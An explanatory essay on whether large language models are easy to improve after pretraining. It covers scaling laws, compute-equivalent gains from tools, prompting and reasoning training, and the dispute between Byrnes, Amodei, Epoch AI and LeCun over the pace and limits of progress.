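# Are large language models easy to improve once they are built? Faster training, images and video, and longer context

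## What "easy to improve" means, and how a GPT-style model is built

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The program is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training on a large body of text sets their values. Most of today's models follow the design of OpenAI's GPT ("generative pretrained transformer") series. A GPT-style model is any transformer (the type of neural network GPT uses) trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

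Training a large language model is expensive. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, cite an estimate of around $50 million for the computing behind GPT-4. Developers have since found ways to train such models faster and to make them handle images, video and much longer documents. Some writers hold that building the large model is the hard part and that these improvements follow easily. Others answer that cheap improvements are few and limited, that most progress comes from compute and data, or that the transformer design itself makes improvement difficult. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "easy" to mean different things.

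### Tokens, layers and attention

A GPT-style model works on tokens, which for text are mostly pieces of words from a fixed list. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*; OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for two models released in August 2025. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 12,288 numbers in each vector and 96 layers.

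Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to mix information from the earlier tokens into the current token's vector. In "Anna lent Tom her bicycle, and he brought it back", this is how the vector for "it" can pick up information from "bicycle". The second part, the feed-forward block, transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token on the list. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

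A token can draw only on earlier tokens inside the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens. The layers operate on vectors regardless of where they came from, so an engineer who can turn a patch of an image into a suitable vector can feed it in alongside the words.

This design is still in use in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company says build on the architectures of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Like GPT-3, they alternate full attention with attention to a narrow band of nearby tokens. Their context window is 131,072 tokens, 64 times GPT-3's. The largest structural change is in the feed-forward blocks. Each layer of the larger model has 128 of them, called experts, and a small router chooses four for each token. The model uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters on a given token.

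### Pretraining and post-training

During pretraining, the long first stage, the network receives passages of text and predicts each next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that came next would have been more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text. The loss measures the model's error. It is the average, over tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gave a probability of one tenth. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens.

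Post-training is shorter and more targeted. Developers train the network on worked examples of the behaviour they want, or they use reinforcement learning, which means having the network generate answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training GPT-4 first to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools such as a web browser.

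### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, and a simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues explain the factor of six. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four. For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, using a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

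The rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with each other in attention. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this is little more than one percent of the total for GPT-3, but it grows with the length of the input, so the rule is less accurate for long context windows. For a model with experts, the rule includes only the parameters used to process each token.

What does the compute buy? Over a wide range, researchers find that loss falls along a regular curve:

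loss = floor + A × compute^(−a)

The loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes that even a perfect language model could not bring the loss to zero. A and a are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs, and a is small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curves without a floor, estimated a at about 0.05. At that value, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3 percent, a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss can therefore save a lot of money, but with the same compute as before, it lowers the loss only slightly. People on different sides of the argument tend to emphasize different effects.

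*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows how the curve follows from a more detailed one. Suppose that the loss has three parts: the floor, a penalty for having too few parameters, and a penalty for having too little data. Each penalty shrinks as a power of its own quantity. With a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer training tokens, and choosing the best balance at every budget gives the compute-only formula. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as budgets grew, developers should enlarge the model much faster than the data. A repeat of the analysis in 2022 found that the two should grow at the same rate. By that measure, GPT-3 had too little data for its size, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. Correcting the ratio improved later models without new techniques, but GPT-3 itself could benefit only through much more training.

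OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a version of the formula with a floor to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began. This is a strong result, but it comes from one company with one consistent training method, and results elsewhere in the literature are more mixed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that, for a family of models called Pythia, leaving out the floor changes the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable where researchers had built them from small models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, which seems right.

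Loss is also only a stand-in for what users care about. OpenAI managed to forecast GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, but the model did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The company also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The scaling law makes it possible to compare unrelated improvements using a single measure, which Davidson and colleagues call the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers apply an improvement to a model trained with compute C and measure the result. They then estimate the compute C′ that would have reached the same result without the improvement. The gain is C′ divided by C. If a better recipe reaches GPT-3's loss with 1.6 × 10²³ operations where the old recipe needed 3.15 × 10²³, the gain is about 2.

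Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5. They worked from published results rather than running experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds and they place little confidence in any single one. The gain also depends on the test. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model post-trained to follow instructions, they estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Some improvements also depend on model size, so a gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

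Compute-equivalent gain does not capture two kinds of progress. The first is faster training in the ordinary sense, where better chips or software finish the same operations sooner and more cheaply. This counts as a gain of exactly 1, because the scaling law relates loss to the number of operations and, as *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) points out, abstracts away from how engineers deliver them. The second is a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4-Flash beat its larger predecessor, V3.2, on many benchmarks in the company's own tests. Fewer parameters make a model cheaper to run, but whether it was also cheaper to train depends on how many tokens it was trained on, so parameter counts alone are not enough to calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

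### Two claims that people run together

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential essay that the writer Gwern published in 2020 after the release of GPT-3, makes two claims about improving models. The first is that improvements are easy once a model exists. Gwern remarks that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". The second is that making the model larger makes later improvements easier. Gwern describes "blessings of scale", meaning that bigger networks learn faster, better and more stably.

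Neither claim implies the other. By the rule above, training a finished GPT-3 on another billion tokens takes about 10²¹ operations, and doing the same for a model with one billion parameters takes 175 times fewer. But if both had originally seen 300 billion tokens, the extra training would take the same fraction of each model's original compute, about a third of a percent. Improvements could therefore take little compute relative to the original training at every size, even if larger models did not respond better to changes. Conversely, large models might respond better to every kind of change while each change still took a great deal of compute.

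The claim that improvement is cheap once a model exists is also ambiguous, because it can refer to improving that model or the next one. A developer can add a post-training stage to a finished network, but a better pretraining recipe is of little use to it without an expensive new run. Brown and colleagues, for example, found after training GPT-3 that a bug had left parts of some test sets in the training data, but retraining cost too much to be feasible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that improvements after training may keep accumulating but are unlikely to lift a model to the level of one that had orders of magnitude more pretraining compute.

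There is some suggestive early evidence for the size claim. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, but this concerns learning from scratch and is weak evidence about altering a finished model. A result from Brown and colleagues is more relevant. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, they rewrote the questions as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved examples in the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of their smallest model by almost 20 percent and raised GPT-3's by 10 percent. However, it changed only the prompt. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques work only on sufficiently large models, but they also say it is unclear how the gains change with training compute.

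### Four measures of ease

The most obvious measure is added compute, meaning the computing an improvement needs as a share of the original training. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open model, gives unusually full figures. Pretraining took about 235,000 GPU-hours (one processor working for one hour), long-context training about 2,000, and post-training about 4,000. Measured in operations, long-context training was 0.6 percent of pretraining, post-training 0.7 percent, and an intermediate stage 2 percent. The two measures differ because the processors ran well below their capacity in post-training. Compute can also be spread unevenly across the later stages. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapts existing models to Cantonese, one reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, while all the other added training used 327. Most of the time in its main runs went into generating answers,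 which the factor of six does not cover. Some improvements need no training but make every answer more expensive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that step-by-step prompting makes a model about 10 times as expensive to run.

Research effort is the work of finding a method that succeeds, and published estimates of what an improvement requires often omit it. Davidson and colleagues, for example, do not count human labour. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that extending the context of its largest model took a single run and added about a day. Post-training took about nine days, because the team had less theory to guide it and had to run each stage several times to find good settings. In *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a corpus of machine-written training text, the final version used 6,144.6 of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours, and exploration used the rest. A second team that copies a published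 recipe can skip much of this work, so an improvement may be easy for later teams even if it was hard to find.

Further training can improve one skill and worsen another because it changes parameters that earlier abilities also depend on. A budget doesn't show these losses. GPT-4 had the same average score before and after post-training on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. But gains on some exams could have cancelled out losses on others, and multiple-choice exams test only part of what a model can do.

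Delivered ability is how much of the advertised improvement a user gets. In a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the author warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without matching gains in real use, but guesses that this inflates estimates of progress only somewhat. For example, a model with a context window of 131,072 tokens can accept that much text, but its effective context, the length up to which it still does a task nearly as well as on short input, may be much shorter. Only testing the model on the task itself can establish its effective context.

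## The case that improvements come easily once a large model exists

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it was the largest neural network anyone had trained. *The Scaling Hypothesis* called GPT-3's design "magnificently obsolete". Gwern reasoned that if a model with so many obvious faults could do so well, correcting them ought to bring large gains. People who hold this view usually rely on several premises, including observations about models and companies. They also draw inferences from these observations, which could be wrong even if the observations are right.

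### The premises

Gwern began with GPT-3's obvious faults. It had learned only from text, and that text excluded PDFs, so it missed large libraries of books and research papers. Its context window was small. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, split numbers and words in awkward places, which made arithmetic and anagrams harder than they needed to be. The prompts in OpenAI's tests were poor, the rules for picking each next token were crude, and nobody had used automated search to tune the network's architecture.

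These limitations of GPT-3 were mostly observed, but the claim that they would be easy to fix is an inference, and it holds better for some than for others. Writing large numbers with commas markedly improved the model's five-digit addition without any further training. Widening the context window is harder because, in ordinary attention, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the input's length.

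A broader version of the argument is based on how researchers make discoveries. Much progress in machine learning still comes from hunches that nobody can properly explain, and newcomers can make useful contributions within months. If researchers keep setting records with so little theory to guide them, the argument goes, easy gains must remain. The observation about how researchers work is fair, but it is weak evidence of how many improvements are left. Without better theory, researchers also have to run experiments to learn whether a hunch works, and experiments on large models are expensive.

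Gwern also argued that success makes imitation easier, quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the atomic bomb. Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some 50% of his way toward that answer". This is an argument by analogy, and the early evidence did not support it. Gwern noted that 152 days after GPT-3's announcement, nobody had released a model that came near it, and attributed this to rivals who had the money and staff but did not believe in scaling. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern counted several organisations with their own GPT-3s by May 2022. Knowing the goal was reachable probably helped them decide to try, but each still had to pay for its own training run.

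The premise about reuse has firmer support. Writing an answer needs only the forward pass, and training GPT-3 took as many operations as writing roughly 900 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The developer pays for training once, and then anyone with access can prompt the model, adapt it to a new task, build it into another system, or train a smaller model on its outputs (distillation). *The Scaling Hypothesis* mentions distilled models that need as little as a hundredth of the original's resources, though the ratio varies widely with the task and how much quality the user will give up.

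Lessons from training one model can also reduce the training the next one needs. Gwern's example is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. OpenAI changed the network repeatedly while training it, then used the final code to train a successor called Rerun from scratch. Rerun needed 20 percent of the training and won 98 percent of its games against the original, which suggests a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 or more. Because OpenAI reused software and experience but no parameters, Rerun is evidence that the next model can be improved, but only weak evidence about altering a finished one. OpenAI noted that it could not have trained this efficiently from the start, because it learned how to do so during the first run.

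The argument from money appears most clearly in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 essay by Andy Jones. In an overhang, people have had the means to build a much more powerful system for some time without realising it. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, so any of them could have afforded $1 billion for a project 100 times larger. Jones thought such projects might be only months away. The essay also lists possible obstacles, including the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of processors and the supply of chips. The chips for GPT-3 alone equalled about 1 percent of quarterly data-centre sales at Nvidia, the main supplier.

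The money did arrive, though it took longer than that. In August 2020, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan described a similar scenario, in which a useful product would attract customers whose payments would fund larger models and better products. He thought it unlikely. In January 2024, after the success of ChatGPT, he wrote that everything he had thought unlikely had come true. But this premise fits awkwardly with the claim that improvement is easy, because progress that relies on new money for larger training runs can be fast and still very expensive.

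The remaining premise is that some problems disappear as models and datasets grow. Gwern collected examples from several kinds of network. In one family of video games, programs that trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while programs that trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had built in nothing for that purpose. Gwern's explanation for these observations is more speculative. It is that a large network contains a vast number of smaller candidate solutions, and as the data becomes more varied, simple, general solutions replace those that merely memorise it. Gwern acknowledged that researchers were still debating the question, and even if the explanation is right, somebody has to pay for the larger model first.

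### How much the improvements were worth

Davidson and colleagues made the main early attempt to measure gains of this kind. They sorted improvements made after the initial training into five groups. The first teaches a model to use tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. The second changes the prompt. The third is scaffolding, software that breaks a task into steps and passes information between several copies of a model. The fourth is solution choice, which means generating many answers and picking one. The fifth improves the data for further training.

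To estimate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, they usually looked for published results in which a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, developers trained Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters, to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its initial training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and it beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20-fold. Training it to use the tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1 percent of the initial training. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

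The other groups gave gains of a similar size:

| Group | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible actions and learns from failures | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times higher |
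| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on maths word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data | Scientific papers cleaned so as to keep the mathematical notation | About 5 on easier science and maths tests, over 67 on harder ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

Many gains in the survey exceeded 20, and the added training typically took less than 1 percent of the original compute. Training on the cleaned scientific papers was the main exception.

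The figures for added training make some of these techniques look less demanding than they are. Several shift computation from training to use, which matters much more for a service with millions of users than for a demonstration. Others need human work. One improvement to the answer-rating method used about 0.001 percent of the original compute, but it relied on people to judge 800,000 steps of reasoning. Even at five seconds a step, that is more than 1,100 hours of labour. Distillation requires a better model as a teacher, so it cannot improve the best model available. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 for Orca, a small model that learned from the detailed explanations of larger ones.

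A large gain can also mean that extra pretraining does little for a particular task. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple curve to results on a hard mathematics test and estimated a gain of 1.2 million from combining cleaned data with majority voting (submitting the most common answer), but they considered some of the estimates from that curve implausibly high. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they repeated the calculation with newer models. The measure is most useful for showing that techniques that need little compute can matter a great deal on some tasks, and much less useful for ranking those techniques.

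The figures also don't show what happens when a developer combines techniques. If the gains multiplied, tools, step-by-step prompting and answer rating would together be worth well over 4,000 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the total is much lower when techniques serve the same task, but they had too few studies to test this. In one small example, the developers of AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, added six techniques in sequence to a model with a billion parameters, which raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7 percent to 12.2 percent. Three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Together, the six were worth about 6 times the training compute, less than many single techniques in the survey. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to work out how fast such gains were growing. They concluded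 that the existing data were not enough to answer the question and that researchers needed to run experiments on how the techniques combine.

### Training models to reason

Davidson and colleagues expected further progress from later improvements, though not from all of them. They thought majority voting might be a one-time gain, because there may not be a much better way to choose among finished answers. They saw more room for progress in tools, prompting and generated training data.

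The largest development since then grew out of step-by-step prompting. A model that writes out its working can use earlier steps to compute later ones, so it does not have to solve a long problem all at once. Early users got this behaviour by asking for it or showing the model examples. Developers later trained models to do it, largely through reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics and programming especially well because software can check the answers. The first models built this way, now called reasoning models, came out in 2024.

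Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up at about that time. It uses four measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, checked how well each curve predicted results in the following months, and repeated this as they added data.

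Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

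This is good evidence that models could still improve a great deal years after GPT-3, and the steeper line suggests more than a one-time gain. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was easy. Epoch AI compared successive models rather than one model before and after reasoning training, so better pretraining may explain part of the change. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer within the same few months, and the analysis does not separate these effects or estimate their cost. Reinforcement learning can take up most of the later budget, as it did in the Cantonese project. The three measures that accelerated also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so the gain may be smaller where answers cannot be checked automatically.

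### What became of GPT-3's flaws

Gwern's list from 2020 makes it possible to check the argument against what developers later did.

| Flaw named in 2020 | What changed | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-4 and Google's Gemini could take in images by early 2024, as Irpan noted | Fixed for images, at a cost that depends on the method |
| Narrow context window | The window grew from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to 131,072 in OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 | Much wider, though models may not use all of it well |
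| Little data and no PDFs | Google trained a model on cleaned scientific papers in 2022, and by 2024 developers were paying for data from outside the public web | Much improved, but good new data is harder to find |
| Poor prompts | Step-by-step prompting and training to follow instructions both arrived by 2022 | Largely fixed |
| Crude ways of choosing output | Answer rating, majority voting and search appeared between 2021 and 2023 | Improved, usually with more computing per answer |
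| Tokens that obscure digits and letters | The token list grew about fourfold between GPT-3 and gpt-oss, and some models learned to use calculators | Still present, with ways around it |
| Training only on the next token | Developers added reinforcement learning after pretraining | Unchanged in GPT-style pretraining |
| A simple, uniform design | Many models now use experts, and some layers attend only to nearby tokens | Mostly unchanged |

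Developers made the most progress on the network's inputs and on how people use its outputs. They largely kept the design that Gwern had called obsolete, and it kept improving. In a 2022 essay, Gwern judged years of work on automated architecture search a waste of compute compared with scaling up a standard model. In the same essay, Gwern suggested that researchers might remove attention altogether and rely on simpler networks. Gwern conceded in a later note that those networks have remained distinctly inferior and that nobody uses them in practice.

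This weakens the argument that large gains are easy to achieve because the design has flaws. An old, inelegant design can still be hard to beat. But the same result also supports the broader argument, since keeping the design let developers reuse software, hardware and experience from one model to the next.

### The problem of hindsight

A sceptic can object that every improvement looks easy after someone has found it. The table above includes failures as well as successes, but it cannot show how hard each success seemed beforehand. Predictions from the time are better evidence of that, and some overestimated the difficulty while others underestimated it.

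Irpan wrote in 2020 that giving GPT-3 anything like intent would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds". By 2024 he had changed his mind. Developers had used a fairly simple method, training models on examples of instructions and good responses with the same next-token objective as before, and for practical purposes it was enough. A model with about 1.5 billion parameters trained this way outperformed an untuned one with 175 billion.

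On several other points, Gwern was too optimistic. In 2022, Gwern expected the largest vision models to become robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, without further specialised research. According to a note from 2025, this remains unproven and researchers have abandoned the line of work. Gwern also expected continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, to emerge naturally from further training. According to the same note, research supports this idea, but developers do not yet use continual learning.

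Both writers graded their own forecasts, and neither was strict. *The Scaling Hypothesis* asked whether GPT-3 would lead to far larger systems trained on text, video, PDFs and robotics, with planning and reinforcement learning added. Gwern answered "Roughly, yes" in October 2025. But the forecast also specified a network that reads in both directions, and GPT-style models still predict from left to right. People whose predictions failed badly may also be less inclined to publish a review of them.

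Written forecasts also don't show how many attempts at improvement failed. On rereading old papers in 2022, Gwern found many elaborate systems that had combined a dozen components for a small gain and that nobody mentioned again, and some whose gains were not real. Anyone who judges the difficulty of improving a model by the techniques still in use will leave out that work. Gwern also found papers that had the right idea, such as training one network on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and compute to make it succeed. Ideas like these became practical once larger models existed, which fits equally well with the claim that scale makes improvement easier and the view that compute accounted for most of the progress. Irpan, who came to expect faster progress than he once had, made rough guesses of how much of it comes from compute rather than better ideas: 50 percent in 2015, 65 percent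 in 2020 and 80 percent in 2024.

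## Two cases against: the cheap gains are bounded, or the architecture is the limit

Critics of this view raise two independent objections. Some accept that easy improvements exist but think they soon run out, so most further progress has to come from more compute and data. Others object to the design itself, because they think a network trained to predict the next token will never understand video, keep lasting memories or learn a job by doing it, whatever engineers add to it.

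### Five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, argues in detail that the gains are bounded. He divides progress since 2018 into five kinds and asks how much each has contributed.

Improvements to the learning algorithm change the network's design or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Byrnes treats the transformer, trained with well-chosen settings, as the one big step. He estimates that everything since then has cut the training compute needed for a given result by less than a factor of 10 in total. Dividing the feed-forward blocks into experts accounts for a factor of 2 or 3, five smaller changes together for less than 1.5, and various newer tricks for perhaps another 2, which makes 9 at the upper end. A tenfold gain over eight years is only about 30 percent a year. Byrnes relies on experiments in *On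 the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, for the older changes, but the factor for newer tricks is a guess.

Long-context methods let a model take in long inputs without running out of memory or needing much extra training. Byrnes considers them very important but could not find a way to quantify them.

Optimizations speed up training on a given set of chips, for example by storing numbers with fewer bits. Byrnes guesses that they could make training 20 times as fast as a careless early version, and still 3 times as fast as a version that engineers have worked on for months. But these gains are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time and a stored number can't take up less than one bit.

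Better data includes machine-written text, distillation and examples written by paid experts. Byrnes thinks better data improves even the best models, since companies would not otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on it. He also credits distillation with most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. One commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough, because as large models improve, smaller and smaller models trained on their output can reach the same score. Further savings from distillation would then depend on someone continuing to pay for better large models.

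The remaining kind covers changes such as reinforcement learning, tools and image input. Byrnes says these can't really be measured as efficiency, which is right for image input but too strong for reinforcement learning and tools. The same commenter pointed out that a small model with reinforcement learning can match a larger one without it, and Davidson and colleagues used this kind of comparison to measure the gain from tools. But no amount of extra training on text lets a model take a photograph as input, so there is no larger text-only model to compare an image model with.

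As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost about 600 times less to train. He finds that cheaper chips, better data and his other categories could plausibly explain the difference.

Byrnes takes this history as modest support for an idea he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The idea is that when people seriously attempt something in machine learning, they quickly get close to the best efficiency that the available data and hardware allow. If this is right, improvements may be easy to find, but only for a short time.

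### The dispute over fourfold yearly gains

Some estimates of progress are much higher. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), writes that companies like Anthropic, which he runs, regularly discover "compute multipliers". Many have the same effect as using about 1.2 times as much compute, some about 2 times, and a few about 10 times. In 2020 his team estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68 times a year, and he guesses it is now "maybe ~4x/year".

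A gain of four times a year compounds to more than 16,000 times over seven years. Even on a looser reading, Byrnes gets at least 3,000 times, which he can't reconcile with a gain of less than 10 times from learning algorithms. He suspects that Amodei is counting some progress twice.

Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of their top speed during training. The company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them lowers the figure to 40 percent. Engineers then restore it to 60 percent. This is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but each chip is doing only as much as it did before the expansion. Anyone who multiplies the growth in chips by the engineers' 1.5 overstates the total. The same error can occur when a new chip handles less precise numbers and engineers adapt the training to suit it, because the saving can be counted under both hardware and algorithms.

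Byrnes objects for a different reason to an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance was halving about every eight months. The transformer's advantage over the older networks it replaced grows with compute, so training larger transformers can look like a series of new discoveries even if nobody has discovered anything.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a long comment on the post that its author says Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote, lists the share of top speed that published training runs achieved. It was 30 percent for a 2019 model, 46 percent for a 2022 model, and 38 to 43 percent for a 2024 model. The comment uses these numbers to criticize Byrnes's figure of 20 for optimizations, but they also support his broader argument, because they suggest that engineers have mostly been keeping up with the demands of larger clusters.

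The comment's other main objection is that the experiments Byrnes relies on tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. Byrnes originally put the gain from learning algorithms at 3 to 5 times, and he raised it to 10 after reading the comments. An estimate that changes this much in response to a list of omissions is not very firm, and Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model.

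A third example in the comment is less convincing. Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Byrnes answers that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. It is also odd to cite an older model's greater efficiency as evidence of steady progress.

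Amodei gives 4 times a year as the rate "today", and several commenters took this to mean that progress used to be slower. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120 times, compared with about 1,000 times at a constant 4. But later in the essay, Amodei treats 4 times a year as the historical trend and mentions 2023 and 2024, so the higher rate can't be entirely new.

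Amodei also notes that the 2020 figure left out hardware and efficiency, which suggests that his new one may include them. If so, multiplying it by the growth in spending is reasonable, but multiplying it by the growth in compute would count better chips twice. Double counting explains only a small part of the disagreement, because Byrnes cites an estimate that chips deliver about 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, and removing that from Amodei's figure still leaves about 3 times a year. Amodei has seen results that outsiders haven't, but he gives no breakdown to check against Byrnes's categories.

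In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the estimate that Byrnes criticised, accepts much of Byrnes's account but still arrives at a faster rate. He guesses that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes to the algorithm could explain this. He thinks that better data and the growing advantage of a few older innovations both play a large part, though he is not sure their effects add up to a gain that large.

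Ho's estimate of 10 times a year and Byrnes's of 30 percent a year are therefore closer than they look, because Ho's includes data and post-training while Byrnes's covers only the learning algorithm. With the data and model size held fixed, Gundlach gets about 1.6 times a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), which is much closer to Byrnes's estimate.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from post-training. This fits Gwern's remark that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists, but it gives little evidence about how much compute it takes to build a model better than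 any so far.

Byrnes makes a good case that better algorithms alone have not produced fourfold gains every year since 2018. His case that the easy gains are small overall is weaker, because he gives no general estimate of the gains from better data or longer context, and either could add more than everything he counts.

### LeCun's objection to next-token prediction

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the GPT-style model itself. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to found AMI, which has raised a reported $1 billion to build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. LeCun accepts that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but in September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that they are not a viable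 path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"*).

He often supports this with a calculation, which the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức sets out in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, or about 115 terabytes in total. LeCun concludes that a small child has taken in more data than the largest models, nearly all of it from watching the world.

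The comparison is less decisive than it sounds. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* describes a podcast interview in which LeCun put the typical training set at 30 trillion tokens, which would be 90 terabytes and almost close the gap. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one second of vision is usually very similar to the next. The calculation does show that text is not the only large source of data, and that a child learns how objects behave from a source that a text-only model isn't trained on, but it doesn't rule out a transformer learning from that source too.

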